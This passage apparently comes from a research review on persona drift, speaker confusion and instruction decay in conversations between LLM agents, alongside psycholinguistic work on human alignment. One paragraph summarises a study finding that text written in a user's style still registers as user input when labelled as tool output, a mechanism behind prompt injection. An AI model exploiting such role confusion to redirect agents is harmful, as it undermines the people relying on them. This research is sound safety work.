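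Wrong labels therefore look like one cause among several. Luo and Laban suggest two others. Training may pull a client back toward the assistant's manner, and one agent's slip may encourage the other's. Projection doesn't change the training, so it's surprising that echoing vanished. The prompts may explain this. SPASM's client prompt reads, "You are a real human with the persona described above," whereas the Salesforce prompts describe a "customer agent" who earns a commission. Once its history was labeled correctly, SPASM's client had a role that was hard to mistake for an assistant's. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, so only an experiment that gives the Salesforce negotiators both kinds of history could show how much the labels matter for them.

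Recording which agent echoed would also help test the label hypothesis. If the responder's messages are labelled "assistant", only the client has a misleading history, so the client should make nearly all the errors. SPASM records only whether either agent echoed. But the echoing rate depended heavily on the client's model, at 57% to 82% when GPT-4o-mini was the client and 9% to 41% otherwise. That fits the hypothesis, although GPT-4o-mini may simply be bad at playing clients.

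### When the partner is the same model

By Luo and Laban's figures for joined histories, people found echoing in an average of 47% of self-play conversations, where both agents run on the same model, and 33% of mixed-play conversations, where they run on different models. Each model plays each part equally often in both averages, so worse clients in one group don't explain the difference. But GPT-4o-mini accounts for much of the gap, and Qwen-Plus echoed more with DeepSeek than with itself. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

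There is a good reason to expect one, though. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain chat models are about the next token when reading different texts. Their measure was entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where *p*ᵥ is the probability the model gives to token *v*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, even when all five had instructions to write as a pirate. The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and largest for those with about 70 billion.

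For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference remained when its own text appeared under the label "user". In self-play, a partner's messages appear under that label, which marks them as someone else's even though their wording is as familiar to the model as its own.

Training seems to determine whether this familiarity depends on the label. G. and Lindsey compared versions of OLMo-3 32B from several stages of training. After training on example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text only under the label "assistant". After further training to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, the effect also appeared under "user". Larger models with more of this further training might therefore have more trouble telling themselves from another copy of the same model. But G. and Lindsey didn't test two agents in conversation, and low entropy is not a judgement about who wrote a text.

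Writing style can also affect who a model internally treats as the speaker, even when the label contradicts it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that text written in a user's style still registered internally as user input when it was labelled as tool output. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke a model's activations down into separate features and found that assigned personas keep a core of features associated with the default assistant, while characters in a story the model narrates do not. A buyer and a seller played by one model may therefore share much of their internal representation, regardless of their system prompts.

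### Do distinct personas help?

A model can fail to recognise its own text if it wrote that text under a strong enough persona. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B summarise news articles under 22 personas and then asked it, under each persona and as the default assistant, whether it had written the summaries. As the default assistant, the model gave an average probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's.

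A colourful persona could still mistake another's work for its own. The pirate persona gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, while the dragon gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's. G. found that the best predictor of a colourful persona's answers was

$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{persona}}(\text{text})$$

which is high when the text is less surprising to the persona than to the default assistant. The comparison leaves out the actual writer. A pirate may thus accept a dragon's text because it is unlike the assistant's, even though it isn't much like a pirate's.

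The professor, the librarian and the default assistant readily claimed each other's text. A polite buyer and a polite hotel clerk would probably belong to the same group, so giving them different jobs may not make their styles different enough to help them keep track of who said what.

Other studies found much poorer self-recognition. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below 90% when asked whether they had written a text. With ten possible authors, a model could presumably reach that baseline by always answering no. When asked to name the author, the models did about as well as chance. These results are compatible with G. and Lindsey's, because a model's predictions can reflect familiarity that it doesn't report. But they suggest that an agent can't reliably correct a wrong label by recognising its own writing.

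A model may also be able to recognize its own words by comparing them with what it had intended to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models can use this comparison to distinguish intended output from inserted text. The comparison would be less useful when a model is talking to a copy of itself, because the copy tends to form similar intentions in similar circumstances. A model's sense of authorship can also be changed without changing the text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues, who could make Llama-3-8B-Instruct claim or disclaim a text by adjusting one direction in its activations.

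Two instances do not inevitably merge into one character. For each conversation in their main dataset, Luo and Laban embedded the client's side and looked for the most similar other conversation. In self-play, the closest match involved the same persona 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The clients therefore remained distinguishable from one another, but this is only weak evidence that they stayed distinct from their partners. Each persona comes with a topic, and two conversations about pensions would match even if the client sounded exactly like its adviser.

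### Impersonation in groups

Speakers are harder to track in groups because the usual chat format has only one "user" label. In a group of five, each agent receives messages from four partners under that label unless the program adds their names. Luo and Laban propose either giving every partner its own label or combining them all under OTHER, but they tested neither version. With OTHER, an agent could recognise its own messages but would have no label to tell its partners apart.

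The main evidence on groups comes from an old study. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had groups of five discuss questions from international opinion surveys. It counted an impersonation whenever an agent introduced itself with the wrong nationality, for example "As the French agent". This happened about once in 200 messages when the agents were told to collaborate. It was rarer when they were told to debate and defend their views, but the study gives two conflicting rates, 0.018% and one in 2,000 (0.05%). The count misses agents that adopted another's viewpoint without announcing a nationality.

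These agents usually claimed a nationality that the previous message had mentioned but nobody in the group represented, rather than taking a partner's identity. Baltaji and colleagues infer that the recent conversation can outweigh an agent's assigned persona, which is a different problem from confusing two speakers.

Even a rare impersonation can corrupt the record of a discussion. In a debate about admitting Ukraine to the European Union, the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent" and argued in favour. The model that summarised the debate credited those arguments to a French agent and didn't mention a Spanish one.

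## How the opening instructions lose their hold

The agents that introduced themselves with the wrong nationality still had the right one in their system prompts. Researchers have offered two explanations for why instructions lose their effect while still in the agent's input. One is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. The other is that training has given the model a default character, the helpful assistant, that it tends to return to. Both could be true, since fading attention would explain why an assigned role weakens and the default character would explain what replaces it.

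### Measuring drift with probe questions

The attention explanation comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a team unconnected with CAMEL. The team had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. In each round, the agent under test answers one message from its partner. Its system prompt might be "Always reply in French", while its partner's might be an instruction to respond with lots of joy.

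After the conversation, the program goes back to each round, replaces the partner's message with a probe question, and has the agent answer it. The probes never enter the conversation itself. A short piece of code scores each answer from 0 to 1, so no human or model has to judge it. For example, one probe asks what the agent does in London as a tourist, and the score is a language detector's probability that the answer is in French.

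The test uses 100 system prompts, each of which sets a language, a character, an answer format, a multiple-choice response or a fact to remember. In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the agent on average followed its own prompt less as the conversation went on. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

The agent also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Some of this is ordinary adaptation, as when someone replies in French to a message in French. But where the two prompts conflict, an agent that adopts its partner's instruction stops following its own. Li and colleagues also ran the test with an empty system prompt for the partner and concluded that the partner's instructions had not caused the drift.

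### Attention to the system prompt

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes each new token from all the earlier ones but doesn't weight them equally. In each of its many attention heads, every earlier token *i* gets a weight α, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues summed the weights on the system prompt:

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{|s|}\alpha_{t,i}$$

Here |*s*| is the number of tokens in the system prompt and *t* is the current length of the text. The researchers tracked π through 12 conversations in the smaller LLaMA2-7B and plotted it for one attention head. π dropped sharply between the agent's turns and stayed roughly level while the agent was writing.

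The partner's text seems to cause the observed drop in attention to the system prompt. Simple dilution would not produce this pattern. If a head spread its attention evenly, π would equal |*s*|/*t*, so a system prompt of 100 tokens would get 20% of the attention at token 500 and 14% at token 700, no matter who had written the 200 tokens in between.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They assume that the vectors representing the system prompt's tokens lie in a narrow cone. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, the vectors for the agent's own text stay close to this cone, while those for a partner's text can point in new directions. If the system prompt spans *d*₁ dimensions and the conversation comes to span *d*₂, the prompt's share of the space shrinks at least about as fast as ε raised to the power *d*₂ − *d*₁, where the small number ε measures how far vectors may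 stray from the cone. With ε = 0.1, each new dimension cuts the share tenfold.

The proof assumes that every attention head maps vectors in the cone back into the cone, which is close to assuming the level stretches it is meant to explain. It also leaves out the layers between attention steps. It shows how the pattern could arise, but not that it arises this way in LLaMA.

### Split-softmax

If the model pays too little attention to its system prompt, one remedy is to make it pay more. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, changes the weights in every attention head before the model uses them:

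$$\alpha'_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if } i\le |s|\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if } i>|s|\end{cases}$$

The system prompt's total share becomes π^*k*, and the rest of the text gets 1 − π^*k*, so the weights still add up to 1. The developer chooses *k* between 0 and 1. At *k* = 1 nothing changes, and lower values favour the system prompt more strongly. With *k* = 0.5, the new share is the square root of the old one:

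| Prompt's share before | Prompt's share after | Each prompt token's weight | Each other token's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | × 2 | × 0.67 |
| 9% | 30% | × 3.3 | × 0.77 |
| 4% | 20% | × 5 | × 0.83 |

The correction is therefore largest where attention has fallen most. For example, a drop from 25% to 4% becomes a drop from 50% to 20%. The tokens within the system prompt keep their relative weights.

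Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions more consistently, but stronger settings lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In early rounds, split-softmax worked better than repeating the system prompt during the conversation, but in later rounds it worked less well.

### What the attention evidence leaves open

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed attention decay and instruction drift together without showing that one causes the other. They measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter chat model but plotted attention for a single head of the 7-billion-parameter one.

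The system prompt can also keep influencing a model that barely attends to it. If an agent was told to write in French and has already done so in five replies, those replies lead the model to continue in French.

Experiments with split-softmax provide somewhat better evidence, because they change attention and measure the result. Increasing attention to the system prompt makes a model follow it more closely, but this could be true even if the drift had another cause. If fading attention were the main cause, split-softmax should have its greatest advantage in late rounds, yet repeating the prompt worked better in those rounds. A more direct test would hold π at its first-round level and see whether the drift disappeared.

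Models also seem to keep access to their instructions even as they use them less. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites earlier experiments in which models still gave answers that fitted their persona when asked directly, while their spontaneous behaviour in the conversation moved away from it.

### Finding the default character inside a model

Training on human feedback is relevant to both explanations. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B attended more to its system prompt with this training than without it, though its attention still declined over the conversation. This kind of training also strengthens the default assistant character.

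Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their procedure was:

1. Write five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as reviewer, jester and ghost, and have the model answer 240 questions under each prompt. This gives 1,200 answers per role.
2. Have another model discard the answers that don't take on the role.
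3. Average the activations over the remaining answers, which gives one vector per role.
4. Compute a default vector in the same way from answers that the model gives as itself.
5. Subtract the average role vector from the default vector.

In symbols, with *R* roles, the Assistant Axis is

$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Projecting the activations of a new response onto *v* shows how close the model is to its default character at that moment.

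Lu and colleagues also calculated the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using the default character. This direction lined up well with the Assistant Axis in all three models. Consultants, evaluators and reviewers lie toward its assistant end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters toward the other.

Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. Qwen normally gave its own name when prompted to act as a debugger. After Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the assistant's end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing base models toward the assistant's end made them produce more descriptions of therapists and consultants. The default character therefore seems to draw on the helpful people described in the original training text, with later training adding to it.

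### Which conversations move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave their default assistant character during a conversation. They had three other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, and gave the tested models no system prompt. The tested models stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

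Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models near their default. Personal distress, demands that the model reflect on its own workings, and requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response. In these conversations, then, the model's position depended mainly on what it had just read. (That message, of course, depended in turn on the conversation so far.)

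These results complicate the idea that training constantly pulls a model back to the assistant persona. The models left that default even though nobody had assigned them another character. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely tethers models to it. They propose activation capping to keep a model close to the assistant persona, but that could be the wrong remedy for an agent meant to play a customer.

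### Assigned characters that fade into the default

The return to the default is clearer when a model starts out playing a character. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The system prompt told the models to stay in character and not reveal that they were AIs.

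Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a fixed list of messages for the other side of each conversation, so a partner's drift couldn't contribute to the model's. The messages were either interview questions about the character's life and opinions or real users' requests to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, added test questions, and compared the answers with those of the same model without a persona.

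The characters faded in both versions, and faster in the one with practical requests. On a personality test, the models' answers moved away from the character's known traits and toward those of the model without a persona. The models used phrases typical of a character less often and phrases such as "As an AI" more often. By the end, an automatic search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers.

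Behaviour that a developer might welcome came back too. When asked about hurting someone, Gemma 3 27B as Lestat gave a violent answer in character at the start but refused after 102 rounds.

Conversation length alone doesn't explain why the characters weakened. The longest conversations still fit comfortably within the models' input limits, and practical requests weakened the characters more than interviews did, even after correction for the number of tokens. This is probably because an interview gives the model more text in the character's voice to continue, while a recipe gives it text that looks much like an assistant's.

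The results don't separate the two explanations, because a model that attends less to its persona would likely fall back on its default style. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the two combine, with the growing conversation diluting the persona description and earlier training taking over. Some of the change is also a more general effect of long conversations, since in conversations with practical requests, even the models without a persona answered general questions less well in later rounds.

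### Why a customer may be harder to sustain than a helper

These findings make it more plausible, though still unproven, that roles unlike an assistant's are harder to keep. An agent playing a tutor, doctor or hotel clerk still sounds much like its role when it slips toward the default assistant character, but an agent playing a customer or patient that slips equally far sounds like its partner.

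Work on simulated students fits the hypothesis. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* simulates students with ADHD who tell a friend about their day at school. It uses only students with moderate or strong symptoms, because earlier work had found that these drifted and that students with mild symptoms or no assigned condition hardly did. Characters that differ more from a calm, organised assistant may therefore be harder to maintain. But a character with few symptoms also has few to lose, so the test would register less drift in any case.

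Other evidence is less favourable. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, emotional disclosures moved the helper away from its default, so a distressed patient might destabilise the doctor. In the Salesforce negotiations, customer agents echoed more than sellers did, but the comparison was uneven. A fair test would have one model play the customer and the clerk in separate conversations, with equally long instructions and a scripted partner, and measure how far each role moved toward the model's default.

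### Drift during long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that had no assigned character but had already done a lot of work in a session. They collected 57 long sessions in which people worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Their program copies a session at some point, asks the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language is, and then discards the copy, leaving the original session unchanged.

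A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounds like a typical assistant. Denying any preference scores high, and declaring a love of Python scores low. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler of the same length as the real session, minus the average score after the session itself. A positive gap means the session's content changed the model's manner.

In the main comparison, 23 models read the same Claude Code session, and the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. The gap was almost zero on factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and small on questions about the model's name and nature. The models still identified themselves as AI but spoke more freely about tastes and experiences.

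This is drift away from the default, the opposite of what happened to the fictional characters. It also seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model near its default, but the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues looked at activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. A model could well stay in its usual state during the task and still answer an unexpected question differently than before.

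The timing fits poorly with a gradual loss of attention. In the study of all 57 sessions, which used Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. But in most of these runs, the models read only a window of roughly 30,000 characters, so the text before the question stopped growing and a gradual loss of attention had little chance to appear. A smaller check with untruncated histories also found no clear growth in the gap, but its margin of error was as large as the average gap.

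When a session becomes too long, the coding tool compresses the earlier history. If accumulated text caused the drift, this compaction should reset it. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points (95% interval −0.074 to +0.019). Ding and colleagues reasonably conclude that compaction does not reliably reset drift, but the average gap in these sessions was only 0.165, so the interval still allows for a reduction of almost half.

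The size of the gap is uncertain too. The average across the 57 sessions was positive when scored by some of the five judge models and negative when scored by others, and the combined estimate was 0.037. The judges were more consistent in how they ranked the models by drift.

The most important limitation of the 23-model comparison is that Claude had written the assistant's messages in the transcript given to most of the models. A model from OpenAI or Mistral, for example, received Claude's messages as its own past turns. Its later answers may show how readily it continues in Claude's manner, rather than how it would change over a session of its own, which Ding and colleagues did not test for the full set of models. A model's readiness to continue in another's manner may be the more useful finding for agent-to-agent conversations, since it suggests that text in the assistant's position can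 change a model's manner even when another model wrote it.

### Does a larger model drift less?

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) found more drift in larger models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, however, found that their larger models lost less of an assigned character over 100 rounds, although even the largest lost a significant amount.

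Ding and colleagues' results allow comparisons between larger and smaller models from the same developer, although the study wasn't designed to examine size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, so the size order here follows their product lines.

| Developer | Drift gap, from smaller to larger models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 0.83; Sonnet 4.5: 0.63; Opus 4.1: −0.05 |
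| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 0.65; GPT-5: 0.28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.43; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.38 |
| Mistral | Small: 0.27; Medium: 0.47; Large: 0.50 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 30B: 0.33; Super 49B: 0.25; Super 120B: 0.83 |
| Cohere | Command R7B: −0.15; Command A: 0.47 |

Larger models drifted less at Anthropic and OpenAI, but mostly drifted more at Mistral, NVIDIA and Cohere. Anthropic's pattern did not hold in tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, where Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest they report, while Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and OpenAI's GPT-6 had 0.01.

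A model can also have a small gap because it had little of the assistant's manner to lose. Opus 4.1 answered personal questions unlike a typical assistant even after meaningless filler, scoring just 0.88 out of 3. After the coding session it scored 0.93, close to Sonnet 4.5's 0.83.

The other two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of conversation partner. Choi and colleagues' models talked to each other, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that this doesn't separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of another model's behaviour. A larger model may be better both at following a persona description and at picking up a partner's manner. Scripted messages would mainly reveal how well it follows the description, while a live partner would bring out both abilities. Nothing in these studies confirms this explanation, but pairing small and large models with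 both scripted and live partners would test it.

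## How people converge when they talk

Like language models, people in conversation tend to become more alike in words, grammar and style, which linguists call alignment. Psychologists have studied alignment for decades but still disagree about its cause. The cause matters when comparing people with AI agents, because each explanation leads to different expectations about when speakers converge.

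### The maze game

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, had pairs of Glasgow students play a computer game in separate rooms. Each player moved a marker through a maze of boxes joined by paths, some of them blocked by gates. To change the gates, a player had to guide the partner onto a switch that the partner couldn't see. Neither player could see the other's marker, so they had to keep telling each other where they were.

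The 29 pairs played 56 games and produced 1,396 descriptions of locations, which Garrod and Anderson sorted into four types. The examples all refer to the same box.

| Type | Example | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Path | From the bottom right, go two along and two up | 36.8% |
| Co-ordinate | C 4 | 23.4% |
| Line | Third column from the right, two from the bottom | 22.5% |
| Figural | Top left corner of the rectangle at the bottom right | 17.3% |

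Garrod and Anderson could compare 20 pairs across two games. Both partners favoured the same type in 10 of these pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. If partners had chosen independently, about six pairs would have matched in each game.

Different pairs settled on different schemes. In the second game, the path, line and co-ordinate types were each the favourite of about a third of the players. So the larger maze that many pairs played on in that game can't explain the matching, even if it made some descriptions more convenient for everyone.

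Players rarely converged by discussing how to describe positions. Garrod and Anderson found explicit negotiation in only 15 games, usually after the players had run into trouble, and the schemes they negotiated predicted 59% of the later descriptions in the same game. Garrod and Anderson propose a simpler process, output/input co-ordination, in which speakers build each description using the rules they needed to understand their partner's last one. A player who has just worked out "third row two along" is likely to answer with something like "second row three along".

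Many players changed schemes, though, which they could not have done if both players in a pair always did this. The number favouring figural descriptions fell from nine in the first game to two in the second, while the number favouring co-ordinates rose from four to eleven. Garrod and Anderson's explanation is that one player often led and the other followed. In one pair, player A used "row" for a horizontal line, then player B began using it for a vertical one. A adopted the new meaning without objecting, whereas B questioned any description of A's that didn't fit. When B later switched to pairs of numbers, A switched too, and they kept to that scheme for their remaining 54 descriptions.

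Players who used the same words didn't always mean the same thing by them. In a maze five boxes wide and five high, the central box is "C 3" whichever corner the players count from. So two players could use the name successfully and discover only at the next box that they had been counting from opposite corners.

### Agreed names for objects

In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark published experiments on lexical entrainment, the tendency of conversation partners to settle on the same words for the same things. One person, the director, described a set of pictures so that another, the matcher, could put a second copy in the same order. When the set contained several shoes, the director needed a specific name such as "loafer". When a later set contained only one shoe, "shoe" would have been enough, but directors often kept saying "loafer", especially if the pair had used that name many times.

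Some directors got a new matcher for the last part. They were more likely than the others to go back to the simpler word.

The two results rule out different explanations. If speakers gave only as much information as the situation required, they would return to "shoe" as soon as the other shoes were gone. They would say "loafer" to anyone if they were just repeating a recent habit. Brennan and Clark concluded that the partners had made a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement, specific to the two of them, about how to think of the object. But a less deliberate process could have a similar effect, since a familiar partner may remind speakers of the words they used together.

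### Grammar

Kathryn Bock showed in 1986 that people also reuse sentence structures, an effect known as structural priming. Her participants heard a sentence, repeated it aloud and then described an unrelated picture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Syntactic Priming* gives the example that after "A dog brought a bone to a girl", people are more likely to say "The woman gave the book to the man" than "The woman gave the man the book". The priming sentence shares no nouns or verbs with the one it makes more likely, so what carries over must be closer to grammar than to vocabulary.

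Pickering and Branigan (1998), in *The Representation of Verbs*, asked people to complete written sentences and found that priming occurred between sentences with different verbs but was stronger when the verb was the same.

In *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, Bock and Griffin (2000) investigated whether structural priming comes from brief activation in memory or a longer-lasting change in how people build sentences. Priming survived ten intervening sentences. Activation should have faded by then, so they favoured the second explanation, which treats priming as a form of learning.

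Participants in priming experiments often speak to nobody in particular, so Holly Branigan and colleagues tested priming between two people who took turns describing pictures to each other. One of them was secretly reading from a script, which let the researchers control the sentence structures the other person heard. The real participants tended to describe the next picture with the structure their partner had just used.

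### Function words

Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002), in *Linguistic style matching in social interaction*, studied unscripted conversations by counting categories of words, including function words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. People use function words whatever the topic and pay little attention to them, so these words are useful for studying style separately from content.

The conversations were one-to-one text chats between students, and President Nixon's talks with his aides on the Watergate tapes. Partners matched each other's style both across whole conversations and from one turn to the next. Neither the participants nor outside judges rated conversations with closer matching as better. On the tapes, according to Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*, partners matched about equally in intensely positive and intensely antagonistic conversations.

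Niederhoffer and Pennebaker therefore suggest that matching reflects how closely two people attend to each other, not how well they get on. People in a furious argument also attend to each other. Pennebaker told Discover that he began to doubt the link between matching and liking when he heard a radio play in which a couple used almost identical language while breaking up.

### Three explanations

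Pickering and Garrod gave the most mechanical explanation. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004), they proposed the interactive alignment account, which works roughly as follows:

1. A listener who hears a sentence activates mental representations of its sounds, words, grammar and meaning.
2. People use the same representations to speak, as they explain in The Psychologist, so whatever the listener has just activated is easier to say next.
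3. The partners take turns as listener, and each one's representations become more like the other's.
4. Alignment at one level encourages it at others. The stronger priming with a repeated verb is an example, since a shared word makes a shared structure more likely.
5. Eventually the partners have similar situation models. Pickering and Garrod describe these as representations of the situation under discussion, covering space, time, causes, intentions and the main individuals.

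On this account, two people can reach a common understanding largely automatically, without first working out what the other knows.

Speakers have to do more to form what Brennan and Clark call a conceptual pact. One partner proposes a way of seeing an object, the other accepts it, and both remember who they made the agreement with.

According to accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues developed from the 1970s onwards, speakers converge on a partner's way of talking to win approval or be understood more easily. They can also move away from it to show distance or loyalty to a group. In a 1977 study by Richard Bourhis and Giles, an interviewer with an English accent asked people learning Welsh why they bothered with a dying language. Learners who valued their Welsh identity responded by broadening their Welsh accents.

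The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Situation | Interactive alignment | Conceptual pacts | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new partner arrives | Recent words and structures carry over | Speakers reconsider the names they had agreed on | Depends on how speakers regard the newcomer |
| Partners share more words | They should share more grammar and meaning too | No particular effect on grammar | Depends on which features have social meaning |
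| Partners dislike each other | They still converge | They keep a pact that still works | They may diverge |

These explanations can all be partly true. A guest might repeat a clerk's sentence structure without noticing, keep using the name they agreed on for a room, and exaggerate a regional accent because the clerk was rude about it. Most of the dispute is about how much ordinary convergence the automatic process can explain.

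### How automatic is it?

In commentaries published alongside the 2004 article, researchers disputed its claim that alignment is automatic. Brennan and Metzing (2004) objected that Pickering and Garrod ignored evidence that people adjust flexibly to particular partners. Shintel and Nusbaum (2004) argued that even recognising speech sounds takes mental resources, because the same sound can signal different things in different contexts. If so, alignment might depend on controlled processing from the first step.

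In their reply, *The interactive-alignment model*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) clarified what they meant by "automatic" and maintained that modelling the partner plays only a minimal role. Their later work discusses how people decide not to align. This makes the account more realistic but harder to test, because a failure to converge might result from a decision rather than be evidence against the mechanism.

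*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews several experiments that change only what people believe about their partner. In one, people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system rather than an advanced one. If hearing or reading a word were all that mattered, the screen should have made no difference. In another, speakers reused the expressions of children and non-native adults more than those of native adults.

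Wu and Cai explain this as an investment. Speakers who doubt that a partner knows many words play it safe by reusing words the partner has already used. This helps explain how much people align, but it doesn't show that they calculate every choice. Priming could bring candidate words to mind, and beliefs about the partner could then make some more attractive than others.

### Measuring who follows whom

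Studies of alignment don't all measure the same thing. Müller-Frommeyer (2019) counted three different measures of style matching alone. A common one, which Molly Ireland and Pennebaker introduced in 2010, compares how often two speakers use a category of function words:

$$\text{LSM}=1-\frac{|r_A-r_B|}{r_A+r_B}$$

Here *r* is the category's share of a speaker's words. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If articles make up 6% of A's words and 8% of B's, the score is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86.

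A high score doesn't show that anyone has adapted. As *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* points out, the two people may have talked alike before they met. The score also doesn't show who adapted to whom, since swapping A and B leaves it unchanged.

Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee introduced a measure in 2011 that deals with both problems. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, uses it to compare chatbots with people. For a feature *t*, such as negation, it is

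$$\text{Conv}(B\to A,t)=P(b^t=1\mid a^t=1)-P(b^t=1)$$

where *a* = 1 if A's message contains the feature and *b* = 1 if B's reply does. In words, it is the chance that B uses the feature after A has used it, minus the chance that B uses it in any reply to A. A positive score means convergence and a negative one divergence.

Suppose that A and B exchange 1,000 pairs of messages. 400 of A's messages contain a negation, and B replies to 120 of those with a negation. B also uses a negation in 120 of the other 600 replies. B's chance of using a negation after A uses one is 120/400 = 0.30, and B's overall chance is 240/1,000 = 0.24. The score is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06.

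If A and B were merely similar to begin with, the score would be zero, because the measure compares B's replies to A with B's own average. To test whether A also follows B, a researcher reverses the roles and counts A's replies to B.

The size of the score needs some care, however. B's overall average includes the replies that followed A's use of the feature, so the formula is equivalent to

$$\text{Conv}=\big(1-P(a^t=1)\big)\big[P(b^t=1\mid a^t=1)-P(b^t=1\mid a^t=0)\big]$$

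In the example, B's chance of using a negation is 0.30 when A has used one and 0.20 when A hasn't. Multiplying the difference of 0.10 by 0.6, the share of A's messages without a negation, again gives 0.06. If A had used negations in 90% of messages, the score would have been only 0.01 for the same difference in B's behaviour. Speakers who write long messages use most common words in nearly all of them, so their scores may be low even if their partners respond to them strongly.

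### How a shared topic can look like alignment

A guest and a clerk will both say "price" more often while they are discussing the price. Suppose they spend half of their exchanges on the price and half on dates. Each says "price" in 60% of messages during the first half and 10% during the second, and takes no notice of whether the other has just said it. Overall, each uses the word in 35% of messages. The chance that both use it in the same exchange is

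$$0.5\times0.6^2+0.5\times0.1^2=0.185$$

The clerk's chance of saying "price" after the guest has said it is therefore 0.185/0.35, or about 0.53. Subtracting 0.35 gives a score of 0.18, three times the score in the negation example, even though neither speaker has influenced the other.

Measuring only function words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Both speakers use more pronouns when they talk about a family, and probably more negations when they discuss a complaint. A better check is to compare B's replies to A with B's replies to somebody else on the same topic. If both sets are equally similar to A's messages, the topic is enough to explain the similarity.

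### Do people repeat each other's grammar in ordinary talk?

In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) tested for structural priming in two large collections of everyday conversation by comparing real sequences of turns with randomly paired turns. Even the random pairs shared some words and structures, although the speakers couldn't have influenced one another.

Repeated words were the biggest influence on repeated grammar. After Healey and colleagues accounted for word repetition, people repeated their own and each other's grammatical structures no more often than chance would predict. In the turn right after a partner's, they repeated the partner's structures less often than chance. They sometimes used the same words but tended to put them into different constructions.

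The likely reason is that a reply has to do something different from the message before it. If a guest asks, "Have you got a room for Friday?", the clerk can say, "Friday's full, but I've got one for Saturday." The reply shares several words with the question, but it would be useless if it copied the question's structure. Healey and colleagues conclude that the need to respond overwhelms priming in ordinary conversation, though they don't deny that priming occurs in the laboratory.

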